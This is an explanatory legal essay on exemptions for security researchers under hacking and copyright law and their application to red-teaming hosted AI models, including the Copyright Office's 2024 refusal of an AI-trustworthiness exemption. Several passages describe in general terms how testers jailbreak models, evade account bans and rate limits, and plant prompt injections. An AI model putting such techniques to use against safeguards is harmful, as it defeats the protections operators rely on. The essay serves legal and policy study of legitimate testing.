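# Legal exemptions for security defenders and what they mean for testing AI models

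## What is a defender exemption, and why does testing an AI model need one?

A defender exemption is any legal rule that frees people doing protective work from a ban that would otherwise cover them. Such rules exist because many statutes contain dual-use prohibitions, which are bans on an act, a tool or a material that serves both attack and defence. Computer-crime law, the familiar example, centres on unauthorised access, which means entering a computer, or part of one, without permission. Both a thief and a researcher looking for the flaw the thief would use can commit it. Copyright law also contains a dual-use prohibition. Publishers often protect software, films and books with an access control, a technical measure that limits access to a copyrighted work (statutes also call it a technological protection measure). Bypassing, removing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's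 authority is called circumvention, which is itself unlawful in the United States, with some exceptions. Other statutes ban certain images, or restrict what people may make and share in connection with weapons.

Most of the exemptions were developed for software security. They cover people doing good-faith research, which means testing to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. People who test AI models now perform many of the same acts, and a few new ones, under rules that lawmakers mostly wrote before such models existed.

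### Why lawmakers ban acts and not only harms

The usual reason is that a prosecutor may struggle to prove that someone was about to commit a burglary, but can easily prove that the person had a crowbar. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) studies offences of this sort, in which lawmakers punish conduct that is harmless in itself to reduce harm from other conduct. Its standard example is possession of burglar's tools. Some jurisdictions require proof of intent to burgle, while in others knowing possession is enough. New York's wording made it possible to convict people for having a screwdriver.

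Such an offence also deters innocent people. Bystranowski and Mungan count this "chilled" conduct as a harm and weigh it against the crimes that the ban prevents. Courts have sometimes found the harm too great. In a 1956 case that Bystranowski and Mungan recount, police in Washington found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a hacksaw in a man's car, and a court convicted him because he could not satisfactorily explain them. The appeal judge reversed the conviction because tools with so many honest uses gave no rational ground for presuming a criminal purpose.

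The main international treaty on computer crime rests on similar, though not identical, reasoning. The explanatory report printed with the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a treaty that dates from 2001, argues that intrusion should in principle be illegal "in itself". One reason is that an intruder may go on to damage data, lock out legitimate users or commit fraud. The other is that the intrusion itself harms owners' interest in running their systems undisturbed. A tester's good intentions address the first concern but not the second. Much of the disagreement about exemptions is over how much weight the owner's objection deserves when the intruder found something the owner needed to know. The report records opposition from people who pointed to intrusions that created no danger or that exposed security weaknesses, and the treaty lets states adopt a narrower offence.

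The treaty also covers "potentially dangerous acts at the source" involving hacking tools, before any attack takes place, because the drafters feared a black market. They debated at length how to treat tools with both criminal and legitimate uses. A ban limited to tools designed exclusively for crime would have been nearly impossible to enforce, and under a ban on every tool, only the owner's intent would have distinguished crime from ordinary work. They settled on tools designed or adapted primarily for committing an offence.

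Neither compromise removes the overlap between the two kinds of user. The CyberUp Campaign's *Legitimate cyber security activities in the 21st century* (2022) says that criminals and defenders often use similar techniques, which leaves intent as the main difference. CyberUp lobbies for a change in British law and surveyed only 15 professionals, so its claim of an expert consensus is weak, but the observation about technique hardly depends on the survey. Researchers who test systems without being invited face the most legal risk. Guinchard, in *Towards a supportive legal environment for global cybersecurity*, argues that independent researchers are vital to finding flaws, partly because no in-house team has every skill needed, and notes that courts in Europe and the United States have convicted some of them of unauthorised access.

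### What people do when they test a model

Most users reach a large AI model through a company's servers. They open an account, send a written request (a prompt) and get back text, images or code. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and may also filter prompts and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce output its developer tried to prevent. It can be a role-play, a request in cipher, or a string of characters that a program found by trial and error. To attempt a jailbreak, a person sends text, sometimes using a script to send thousands of variants. If the company notices and closes the account, the person has to open another to continue.

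Red teaming is broader than jailbreaking and means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. A red team may use jailbreaks, but it may also plant hostile instructions in a web page that the model will read, or try to use the model's access to other software against its owner. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a cyber evaluation, the tester might give the model a program with a known flaw, let it write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and run the exploit to see whether it works. In a biology evaluation, the tester asks the questions an attacker would ask, and an expert grades the answers.

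Trustworthiness research examines AI for bias, harmful output and similar faults that are not security flaws in the usual sense. Researchers use prompts and accounts, as security testers do, but an exemption for "security" testing may not cover their work.

All of this work generates output, which testers normally store so that others can check their findings. In older kinds of security research, such as probing a web server, the researcher can often stop once it is clear that they could get in. A model tester, however, can confirm that a model will produce forbidden material only by getting the model to produce it. Where the law bans the material itself, the file kept as evidence is illegal.

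The company that runs the model may also object to testing, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) identifies two American statutes it could use to sue testers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and section 1201 of the copyright statute, which bans circumventing access controls on copyrighted works. The paper concedes that applying hacking law to attacks on models is complicated. Its stronger evidence comes from outside AI, where security researchers have already faced claims under the hacking law and found section 1201 enough of an obstacle to ask for an exemption from it.

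### Six forms an exemption can take

Drafters can define the offence so that it does not cover defenders' work. The Convention on Cybercrime covers only access "without right", which, according to its drafters, excludes testing authorised by the system's owner. This wording does not protect independent testers who work without the owner's permission.

An intent requirement makes an offence depend on what the accused meant to do. Under the same treaty, making or possessing a hacking tool is an offence only if the person means it for use in one of the listed computer crimes. The drafters added this requirement to avoid criminalising people who build tools to counter attacks. But it may not protect testers if the offence of illegal access does not itself exempt security testing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised this objection to a draft United Nations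 cybercrime treaty, arguing that a tester who intends to test would then also intend an offence, so the ban would cover the tool too.

A statutory exception permits a named activity that a broad ban would otherwise cover. Section 1201(j) of the American copyright statute, as set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, permits circumvention for security testing. It defines security testing as good-faith work on a security flaw with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator. In a passage that Digital Law Online reproduces, members of Congress compared this to testing a door lock. A prospective buyer may try the lock in the shop with the shop's consent, or buy it and test it. A person testing a hosted model cannot buy the model in this way, because it stays on the company's servers.

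With an affirmative defence, the act remains an offence, and once charged, the accused must raise the defence and often prove it. CyberUp wants such a defence added to Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Courts would weigh the likely harm and benefit of the intrusion, whether the person acted proportionately and in good faith, and whether they were competent to do the work. Guinchard favours a public-interest defence over redrafting the offence, arguing that the real questions about research are whether it was necessary and proportionate, and that criminal law usually handles such questions through defences.

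A state can also license named people or bodies to do things that are otherwise illegal. For example, American doctors registered to prescribe opioids may do what would otherwise be drug dealing. Similarly, an authorised tester in AI is a person or body that a government has named and allowed to run tests that would otherwise be criminal. The British power to authorise testers covers tests involving illegal sexual imagery.

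Last, those who could bring a case may promise not to. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action. The US Justice Department's charging policy on good-faith security research is a promise by prosecutors, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies make one too. Guinchard is sceptical of relying on prosecutors' guidelines, and cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for the view that such guidelines cannot replace reform of the criminal law.

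The forms differ most in who has to prove what and in whether they help against a private lawsuit. The table shows the usual rules, mainly in American law, though a particular statute can differ.

| Form | Burden of proof | Effect on a civil suit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower offence | The prosecutor or plaintiff must prove that the conduct falls inside the ban | Defeats a suit based on the same ban, but not one for breach of contract |
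| Intent requirement | The prosecutor must prove the intent | Helps only if the civil claim requires the same intent |
| Statutory exception | In a civil suit, the person claiming it; in a criminal case, the statute decides | Defeats a suit under that statute, not under others |
| Affirmative defence | Usually the accused, often to a standard below "beyond reasonable doubt" | None, unless lawmakers extend it to civil claims |
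| Licence for named persons | The accused typically produces evidence of the licence, and the prosecutor must then disprove authorisation | None, unless lawmakers provide for it |
| Promise not to prosecute or sue | No fixed burden; the promisor first judges whether the tester met the conditions | Covers only suits by whoever made the promise |

A legislature has some freedom to choose between these burdens. In *Smith v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids shifting the burden to the accused only where the defence would negate an element of the crime. Smith had to prove his claim that he had withdrawn from a conspiracy, because withdrawal presupposes that he had once joined. SCOTUSblog's *When a defense is just a defense* adds the practical argument that persuaded the court: the defendant knows what steps he took to leave, while the government could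 hardly prove that he never withdrew. This matters to testers because the prosecutor must prove lack of permission if it is part of the offence, but the tester may have to prove permission if lawmakers make it a defence instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022) illustrates a middle position. Two doctors had received sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing outside the limits of their licences. The court ruled that once a doctor produces some evidence of authorisation, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. It also rejected the government's proposal to ask whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort in good faith. The justices were interpreting one drug statute, so the rule does not automatically apply elsewhere, but any exemption for "good-faith"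 research raises the same question of whether to judge testers by what they honestly believed or by what a reasonable tester would have believed.

Lawmakers who want easy prosecutions have a reason to make the accused prove a defence. Bystranowski and Mungan give the example of a ban on gifts to officials that allows a defence if the official did no favour in return. If neither side produces evidence about a favour, the official is convicted under this law but would be acquitted under an ordinary bribery law. They still think the defence is much better than a bare ban, and suggest a standard of proof that an innocent person can realistically meet. A tester with dated logs and a written protocol is well placed to meet such a standard, but an honest hobbyist who kept no notes is not.

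In civil suits the burden falls on the defendant more plainly. *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation*, by Mann, describes a 2025 Supreme Court decision about pension law, Cunningham v. Cornell University. The court applied a general rule that whoever claims an exemption written separately from a prohibition must plead it and prove it. A plaintiff can therefore get past the first stage of a suit by alleging only the prohibited act. The court presented this rule as a settled way of reading statutes, though Mann doubts that the ruling will matter much outside pension law. Under the rule, a researcher sued for circumvention would have to prove that the security-testing exception applied, and might have to pay for a legal defense even if it did.

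Civil liability matters for academics. Circumvention is a crime only when someone does it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which excludes much university work. But anyone injured by a violation can sue regardless of the researcher's motive, and may choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

### One researcher, four acts

Suppose that a university researcher wants to know how safe a hosted model is. The researcher has no contract with the company beyond the terms every user accepts, holds no government appointment, and intends to report the findings. The researcher does four things:

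- (a) jailbreaks the model and, after the company bans the account, opens a new one;
- (b) has the model write an exploit and run it;
- (c) checks whether the model makes illegal sexual images;
- (d) asks the model for help with a pathogen.

This single research project raises at least four legal problems, under hacking law, copyright law, the law on sexual imagery, and the law on weapons and exports. An exemption from one ban may also depend on compliance with another. Section 1201(j), for instance, protects a security tester only if the act violates no other applicable law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the statute names. Fraud law may apply too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that looser enforcement of hacking and copyright law has led many researchers to believe that they face only civil liability, although hardly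 anyone has worked out how criminal fraud law applies to their methods. A researcher who gives a false name to open the second account in (a) faces that uncertainty.

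## How does anti-circumvention law exempt security researchers?

Congress added section 1201 to American copyright law in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Security researchers can look to two sets of exemptions. Congress wrote one set into the statute, and officials publicly reconsider the other every three years and explain their decisions in writing. The record of those reviews shows which conditions hindered researchers and what persuaded officials to drop them.

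### One ban on the act and two on the tools

Section 1201 was a response to piracy, but it also affects security research because copyright protects software as well as films. A researcher who wants to examine the program inside a car or a pacemaker often has to get past encryption or a password first. Even a weak measure can count as an access control. Under the statutory text published by the U.S. Copyright Office, a measure qualifies if it ordinarily requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

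Anti-circumvention law contains three bans. The first prohibits circumventing an access control. The second prohibits supplying tools that defeat access controls, and the third prohibits supplying tools that defeat measures against copying and other uses reserved to the copyright owner. The two tool bans apply to anyone who makes, imports, offers or provides a tool if it is designed mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention.

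Statutory damages apply to each tool supplied as well as to each act of circumvention. A court can also order the violations to stop, impound equipment, and triple the award against someone who offends again within three years of a judgment. It can reduce the award for people who prove they had no reason to think they were breaking the law, and it must cancel damages for a nonprofit educational institution that proves this.

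The maximum criminal penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both double for later offences. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt from the criminal provision, but it does not mention their staff.

### Three permanent exceptions

Section 1201(f) lets people reverse-engineer a program, which means taking it apart to learn how it works. Anyone with a lawful right to use their copy may circumvent the access control on a particular part of the program, but only to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it. That information must not already be readily available to them, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. They may also build and share tools for this purpose, again only for compatibility.

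Subsection (f) rarely helps security researchers, because someone looking for a flaw is usually not trying to make two programs work together. Even people who were trying to do that could not be sure that (f) protected them. According to Project DISCO's *Interoperability and the Copyright Office's Section 1201 Report*, the Copyright Office asserted in several proceedings that (f) did not let consumers circumvent a lock for this purpose, and later corrected itself.

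Section 1201(g) covers encryption research, meaning work to find flaws in the encryption applied to copyrighted works, done to advance the field or to help develop encryption products. The researcher must meet four conditions:

- they obtained the encrypted copy of a published work lawfully;
- the research requires the circumvention;
- they made a good-faith effort to get authorisation beforehand;
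- the act does not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Meeting all four conditions may not be enough, because a court must also consider how the researcher spread the findings, whether they study, work or have training in encryption, and whether and when they notified the copyright owner. Self-taught hobbyists are at a disadvantage, as is anyone whose published findings might help an infringer, since they can't know beforehand how a judge will view the publication.

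Section 1201(j), on security testing, comes closest to what most researchers do. It requires testers to have the owner's or operator's permission, to access the system only to test it, and to comply with other laws. A court then considers whether the tester used the results solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester handled the results in a way that does not help infringers or intruders. These factors suit a consultant working for a client much better than a researcher who publishes a warning because the manufacturer has ignored a flaw.

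The main complaint was that testers who do not own a system must ask its owner for permission. In *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017), the security firm Rapid7 said this limited the exception and recommended removing the requirement entirely.

The Copyright Office came to agree with much of this criticism. In the Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2015), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, found (f), (g) and (j) inadequate for the research petitioners wanted to do. Two years later, the Office advised Congress to widen the provisions on security and encryption research but keep the basic framework, as announced in *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201*. The technology news site Techdirt quotes the Office's advice that Congress consider broadening (j)'s definition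 of security testing, easing its permission requirement, and either abandoning or clarifying its list of factors. Congress has not made any of these changes.

### The three-yearly rulemaking

A congressional committee worried in 1998 that a flat ban would block lawful uses that the permanent exceptions missed. Congress therefore created what the committee called a "fail-safe" mechanism, through which officials can suspend the ban on circumvention for particular classes of work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) sets out the steps:

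1. **Petition.** Anyone may propose an exemption. A short description in plain terms is enough at this stage.
2. **Evidence.** The Office groups the proposals into classes and takes three rounds of written comments. Supporters present their whole case, opponents answer it, and supporters reply without adding new evidence. Online hearings follow, on points that the written comments left unclear.
3. **Recommendation.** The Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and then recommends which exemptions to grant, with proposed wording.
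4. **Rule.** The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, adopts the final rule.
5. **Expiry.** Each exemption lasts three years and lapses unless the Librarian renews it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists what the evidence must show at the second step, which is the hard one. It must show that the class includes copyrighted works and that the proposed use is probably noninfringing. It must also show that the legal ban, rather than another factor such as market trends, is causing the difficulty, and that the ban is harming such uses or is likely to within three years. "Mere inconveniences" and individual cases do not count, and showing that a use is plausibly lawful is not enough. This standard is awkward for researchers because the best evidence of harm is the research that the ban kept them from doing.

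Until 2018, supporters of an exemption had to make a new case for it in each round, though they could argue that the old conditions still held. Renewal is now easier if nobody seriously objects. A petitioner writes a paragraph or two explaining why the exemption is still needed and declares that nothing material has changed. Opponents must produce evidence of new facts or law. An exemption still lapses if nobody petitions to renew it. In 2024 this happened to only one exemption from the previous round, which let disabled players circumvent locks on video games to use alternative controllers.

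### The security-research exemption since 2015

The Librarian first adopted a general exemption for security research on consumer devices in 2015, and its definition of good-faith research has barely changed since. Under the current wording (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), a researcher may access a program only for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a security flaw. The work must take place "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The researcher must use the resulting information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or the people who use them, and must not use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

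The conditions around this definition have loosened considerably:

| Condition | 2015 | 2018 | 2021, renewed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people may test | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implantable medical devices not meant for patients | Any lawfully acquired device; other systems with the owner's or operator's permission | As in 2018 |
| Setting | A "controlled" environment designed to avoid harm | An environment designed to avoid harm | As in 2018 |
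| Breach of another law | Forfeits the exemption | Forfeits the exemption | Does not forfeit it, but other liability remains |
| Start | After 12 months, except for voting machines | At once | At once |

The 2015 version was a compromise. Academic researchers had asked for an exemption covering all software. General Motors and several trade associations opposed this, arguing partly that manufacturers often authorise independent research anyway. The federal agencies for transport, the environment, and food and drugs had safety concerns, while NTIA supported the broad version. The Register concluded that security research was probably fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses for purposes such as research and criticism. But the evidence was mostly about consumer products, and she would not extend the exemption to systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic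 control. The 12-month delay gave the other agencies time to respond. It did not apply to voting machines because nobody had offered a safety reason for waiting.

Opponents also wanted to require researchers to tell the manufacturer about a flaw before telling anyone else. The Register favoured responsible disclosure but declined to define it, because opinion was so divided. Instead, she relied on the condition that findings be used "primarily" to promote security. This condition is looser than the factor in (j), which is whether the results served "solely" the security of the owner or operator, and it also counts benefits to users. A researcher who warns the public can meet it without the manufacturer's cooperation.

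By 2018 researchers could point to many more projects that the device list had stopped, which persuaded the Register to drop the list. The Justice Department's computer-crime section had written to support removing the restriction to consumer products, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2018 rule. The Register also dropped the word "controlled" because researchers had complained that it was ambiguous, but kept the other conditions they had challenged, finding no proof that these were obstructing lawful research.

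The 2018 change also brought back a requirement to get the owner's or operator's permission for some work. The Register had in mind systems such as building automation, which a researcher cannot buy like a thermostat. Independent researchers therefore gained a great deal of freedom to study things they could buy, but very little to study systems that others control.

Until 2021, the temporary exemption required researchers to comply with other laws. A researcher who broke an unrelated law while testing also lost protection under copyright law, and so could be liable under both. NTIA had proposed replacing this condition with a reminder that other laws still apply. The Justice Department told the Copyright Office in 2018 that it could accept removing the phrase "any applicable law", but wanted to keep the reference to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The current text satisfies both agencies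 by naming the Act only to warn that research qualifying for the exemption may still incur liability under it. On this point, the temporary exemption is now more generous than (g) and (j), which still depend on compliance with other laws.

Nobody opposed renewing the exemption for security research in 2024. The petitioners cited research on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance. The exemption now runs until October 2027. In the same round, the Librarian of Congress refused to add an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI.

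### The gap over tools

The Librarian can suspend the ban on circumvention but not the two bans on tools, and the statute prevents anyone from using a temporary exemption as a defence to a claim about tools. A researcher may therefore be free to break a lock while a colleague is forbidden to supply the software for doing so. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that distributing a tool seemed to be illegal even where an exception covered its use.

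The permanent exceptions allow some tools. Under (g), researchers may make a tool for their own encryption research and give it to a collaborator or to someone checking their results. Section (j) looks broader, since it lets people produce and distribute tools for security testing "notwithstanding" the ban on tools for access controls. But the tool must not "otherwise" violate that ban, so it is unclear how much (j) permits. These provisions cover a tool only if its sole purpose is research that meets their conditions. Researchers wanted the temporary exemption because they often could not meet those conditions.

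The legal risk depends on the tool. A congressional committee, in a passage reproduced by Digital Law Online, believed that generally available tools for testing encryption would stay legal because they have a substantial commercial purpose of their own. That reasoning doesn't cover a program written to defeat one manufacturer's lock. Bishop Fox, a security firm with an interest in the question, warns that organisations supplying such technology to researchers risk lawsuits and criminal penalties.

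The gap has also narrowed some of the exemptions. In 2015 the Register refused to let mechanics circumvent locks on behalf of vehicle owners, partly because doing it as a service came too close to trafficking. She noted that Congress had passed a special act in 2014 to let other people unlock phones for their owners.

The first disputes to alarm researchers were about publishing and selling rather than testing. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the digital watermarks it planned to use against copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded, and gave up the chance of a prize so that they could publish. In April 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned them in a letter that presenting the paper could expose them to action under the DMCA. In response,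 they withdrew it from a conference and, with the EFF's help, sued for a ruling that publication was lawful. The industry said it had no intention of suing, and the team presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed the case, so no court decided whether the threat had any legal basis.

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he gave a talk on weaknesses in e-book security. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe e-books. Sklyarov spent several weeks in jail. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him in return for testimony, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted the company. The charges concerned a commercial product, so the case is a poor guide to the risk for a university researcher, but it showed that prosecutors were willing to charge an individual programmer under the tool ban.

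Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked the Copyright Office for the 2015 exemption in a *Long-Form Comment*. In 2016, he and the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, represented by the EFF, sued the Justice Department to challenge section 1201 itself. They argued that its bans on circumvention and circumvention tools violated the First Amendment, and that the rulemaking amounted to a licensing system for speech. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for circumvention.

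In *Green v. Department of Justice*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2022 to block enforcement of the anti-circumvention law while the case continued. The government had conceded that publishing Green's book would not break the law. Huang wanted to supply a device for getting past locks on video, and the court reasoned that the statute regulates what code does, not what it expresses. In 2024 the same court rejected the broader challenge to the statute and the rulemaking. Researchers can still argue, case by case, that a particular application of the law is unconstitutional. The government's concession helps people who write academic books more than people who want to release working tools.

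### The European approach

The European Union's Copyright Directive of 2001 has a similar structure but no three-yearly rulemaking. Article 6 requires member states to protect access controls against people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing them, and to ban tools under tests much like the American ones. Where the controls block certain lawful uses, including some non-commercial scientific research, states must ensure that copyright owners make those uses possible, but this gives researchers no right to circumvent the controls themselves.

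Recital 48 in the directive's preamble adds that this protection should be proportionate and should not hinder research into cryptography. A recital guides interpretation but does not itself create an exemption, and this one does not mention security research in general.

For software, however, a separate directive on computer programs mostly applies instead of Article 6. It targets people who circulate tools whose sole intended purpose is to get past a program's protection, or who possess them for commercial purposes. It does not separately ban the act of circumvention, and it lets a lawful user study and test how a program works while running it. A European researcher examining ordinary software therefore has less need of an exemption for circumvention than an American researcher, although national laws differ and copying the program may still infringe copyright.

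## Is jailbreaking an AI model circumvention?

The U.S. Copyright Office thinks jailbreaking an AI model is probably not circumvention, although its view does not bind courts. The Office took this position in 2024, when it refused an exemption that AI researchers had requested. It refused mainly because, as far as it could tell, the ban on circumvention did not cover what they were doing.

### From bias to trustworthiness

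In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. The U.S. Copyright Office listed the petition as Class 4 among that round's seven new proposals. Weiss did not suggest wording for the exemption or take part in the hearings, so other people shaped the request.

HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive outside hackers' reports of flaws, supported the petition but thought it too narrow. So did OpenPolicy, a policy firm, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research. A tester might also find that a model impersonates people or produces sexual images, which the existing exemption for security research might not cover. Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined later and proposed calling the whole subject "trustworthiness". Weiss endorsed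 the wider version.

The supporters modelled their draft on the security-research exemption. The draft, set out in Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Testers had to meet the same condition about avoiding harm and use the results primarily to make the system more trustworthy.

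The draft also copied a condition that testers work on a lawfully acquired device or have the operator's permission. This would have ruled out most of the research the draft's supporters described, because people who jailbreak a hosted model have not acquired it and the company's terms usually forbid jailbreaking. The Register of Copyrights and NTIA, the agency she must consult, both noticed the problem.

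### Objections and official support

The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared the exemption would apply to disc players and televisions, because manufacturers were adding AI to them. A lawyer for trade associations in film, music, games and news said it could cover "any computer under the sun".

A more damaging objection was that the supporters had not identified an access control or explained how they would get past it. The supporters had mentioned password-protected accounts, but nobody was proposing to break a password. The opponents argued that the real obstacle was the terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 cannot release anyone from a contract. They also thought Congress and regulators, who were already working on AI, should settle the matter.

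In reply, the supporters listed the measures that researchers encounter: prompt filters, output filters, account suspensions, and rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers conceded that terms of service are not an access control, but argued that the technical measures companies use to enforce them are. They noted that the statutory definition of circumvention includes merely avoiding or bypassing a measure. They also asked the Office to say so explicitly if it thought that none of these measures counted.

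The Justice Department's computer-crime section backed an exemption. In an April 2024 letter, which supporters quoted at length, it wrote that good-faith research on harmful outputs "should be similarly exempted," as security research was. It thought the existing exemption covered many kinds of research on the security of AI models, but perhaps not research on bias. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support and asked that any exemption include clear signs of good faith.

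If the Office concluded that any of the techniques counted as circumvention under the statute, NTIA (2024) wanted it to grant the exemption without the condition about lawful acquisition or permission. If the Office concluded that none did, NTIA wanted it to say so plainly, because NTIA thought the uncertainty itself burdened research.

### Why the Register saw no circumvention

The Register first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that companies host online, because nearly all the evidence concerned those systems. Nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on models that people can download. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which the supporters had cited, observes that independent testers concentrate on Meta's open models because they can test them without losing an account.

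She then accepted much of the supporters' case, agreeing that the research was valuable and, if it used copyrighted material at all, was probably fair use. But she was unsure what copyrighted work a jailbreak gave anyone access to. A hosted system includes an interface, filters and other programs, some of them probably protected by copyright. Whether copyright protects the model itself is unsettled, and users may never reach the model directly, because other programs carry messages to and from it. She left these questions open and turned to whether each measure was an access control and whether the researchers circumvented it.

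**Accounts.** A login system is a standard example of an access control, because the user must supply a password or an API key (a string of characters that identifies a customer's software). A researcher who hacked the login could therefore violate section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban logs in with valid credentials. Most federal district courts that the Register cited had held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention, and some had held this even where the user obtained access by deception. She relied particularly on a 2004 case, I.M.S. v. Berkshire, in which the defendant had entered a password that the plaintiff had generated. The court reasoned that this did not bypass the login system in its "gatekeeping capacity".

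**Rate limits** require users to limit how often they send requests, not to supply anything. One workaround is a script that waits longer after each refusal. This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. Another workaround is to rotate between internet addresses. On that method, the Register cited a 2016 case about a website that blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected the circumvention claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

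The Register described three kinds of safeguards against harmful output. External filters check prompts before they reach the model or outputs before they reach the user. System prompts are hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. Alignment training adjusts the model itself to make it less likely to produce objectionable output. In her view, none of these requires users to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access. Users type a request and usually receive an answer, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters.

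She supported this partly with evidence that the filters are unreliable. Kang and colleagues had found in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023) that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody tried to evade them. This evidence is the weaker part of her argument, since an ineffective measure can still count as an access control. Her better point is that the filter lets people use the system and blocks some of the results, rather than keeping people out.

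Even if a safeguard were an access control, she doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent it, because the system processes the prompt like any other. The filter still runs, and the model still has its training. The adversarial suffix, a string of apparently random text added to a prompt that the model would otherwise refuse, was the closest thing in the record to traditional circumvention. She was not convinced that even a suffix impaired the training more than a clever role-play did, or an innocent prompt that happened to produce forbidden output. She took a similar view of fine-tuning (training a model further on new data), because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

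A judge could disagree with the Register about the prompts. In ordinary English, someone who words a request so that a filter misses it has avoided the filter, and the statute uses the word "avoid". The Register's answer depends on distinguishing between defeating a measure's purpose and interfering with its mechanism, which is sensible, but the statute's wording does not require it. The requirement that a measure control access to a copyrighted work gives testers a firmer defence.

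The Register did not address by name prompt injection, the technique of planting instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Her reasoning probably extends to it when the only result is a harmful answer, because the planted text reaches the model in the ordinary way. It fits less well if the instructions make the model open protected files that the tester could not otherwise read.

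### Why the petition failed on causation

The supporters also had to show that section 1201 itself held researchers back. Their best examples concerned lost accounts. *Masterkey* (Deng et al., 2024) excluded Baidu's chatbot Ernie from its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened new accounts and finished the project. The company also added a general threat of legal action to its terms.

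The Register accepted both cases as some evidence that account controls hinder research. But neither case showed that anyone had abandoned research for fear of section 1201, and an exemption would not have stopped Baidu or Midjourney from closing accounts. The academics themselves had said that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". The Register also listed several studies that had tested jailbreaks on hosted models without apparent difficulty.

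NTIA reasonably answered that a user agreement and a statute can both deter the same person, and that breaching the agreement may have milder consequences than violating section 1201. The supporters also cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals expressed concern about legal risk, and they noted that the Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier rounds. The Register agreed that such proof was not always necessary. But because she doubted that a claim against these researchers would succeed, she wanted at least one concrete example of research that section 1201 had deterred.

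That demand is hard to meet, since abandoned research leaves little trace. Still, an exemption would not have addressed the problem the supporters had documented best, which was companies' control over accounts.

A future petition that gets past this point will also face the Register's "significant reservations" about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers. Running a large model costs money, and she would want to consider the risk of abuse and whether the exemption would make companies less able to offer free or cheap access.

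### What the refusal is worth to testers

The Library of Congress adopted the recommendation in October 2024, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). The exemption's supporters lost but received most of the clarification they had requested. The Register opposed the exemption partly because it might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law, when they probably were not.

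In some ways her reading is more generous than the exemption would have been, because it does not depend on the tester's good faith or use of the results, and it does not expire after three years. A researcher who receives a letter alleging that jailbreaking violates section 1201 can cite in reply a detailed analysis by the office that runs the exemption process.

If a judge disagreed with this favourable analysis, the researcher would have no exemption to rely on. The exemption for security research would rarely help, because someone testing a hosted model has neither acquired it nor obtained the operator's permission. NTIA had suggested reading that exemption's phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" broadly enough to include some research on bias and other harmful output. The Register declined, partly because the condition about acquisition or permission would still have excluded most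 of the researchers.

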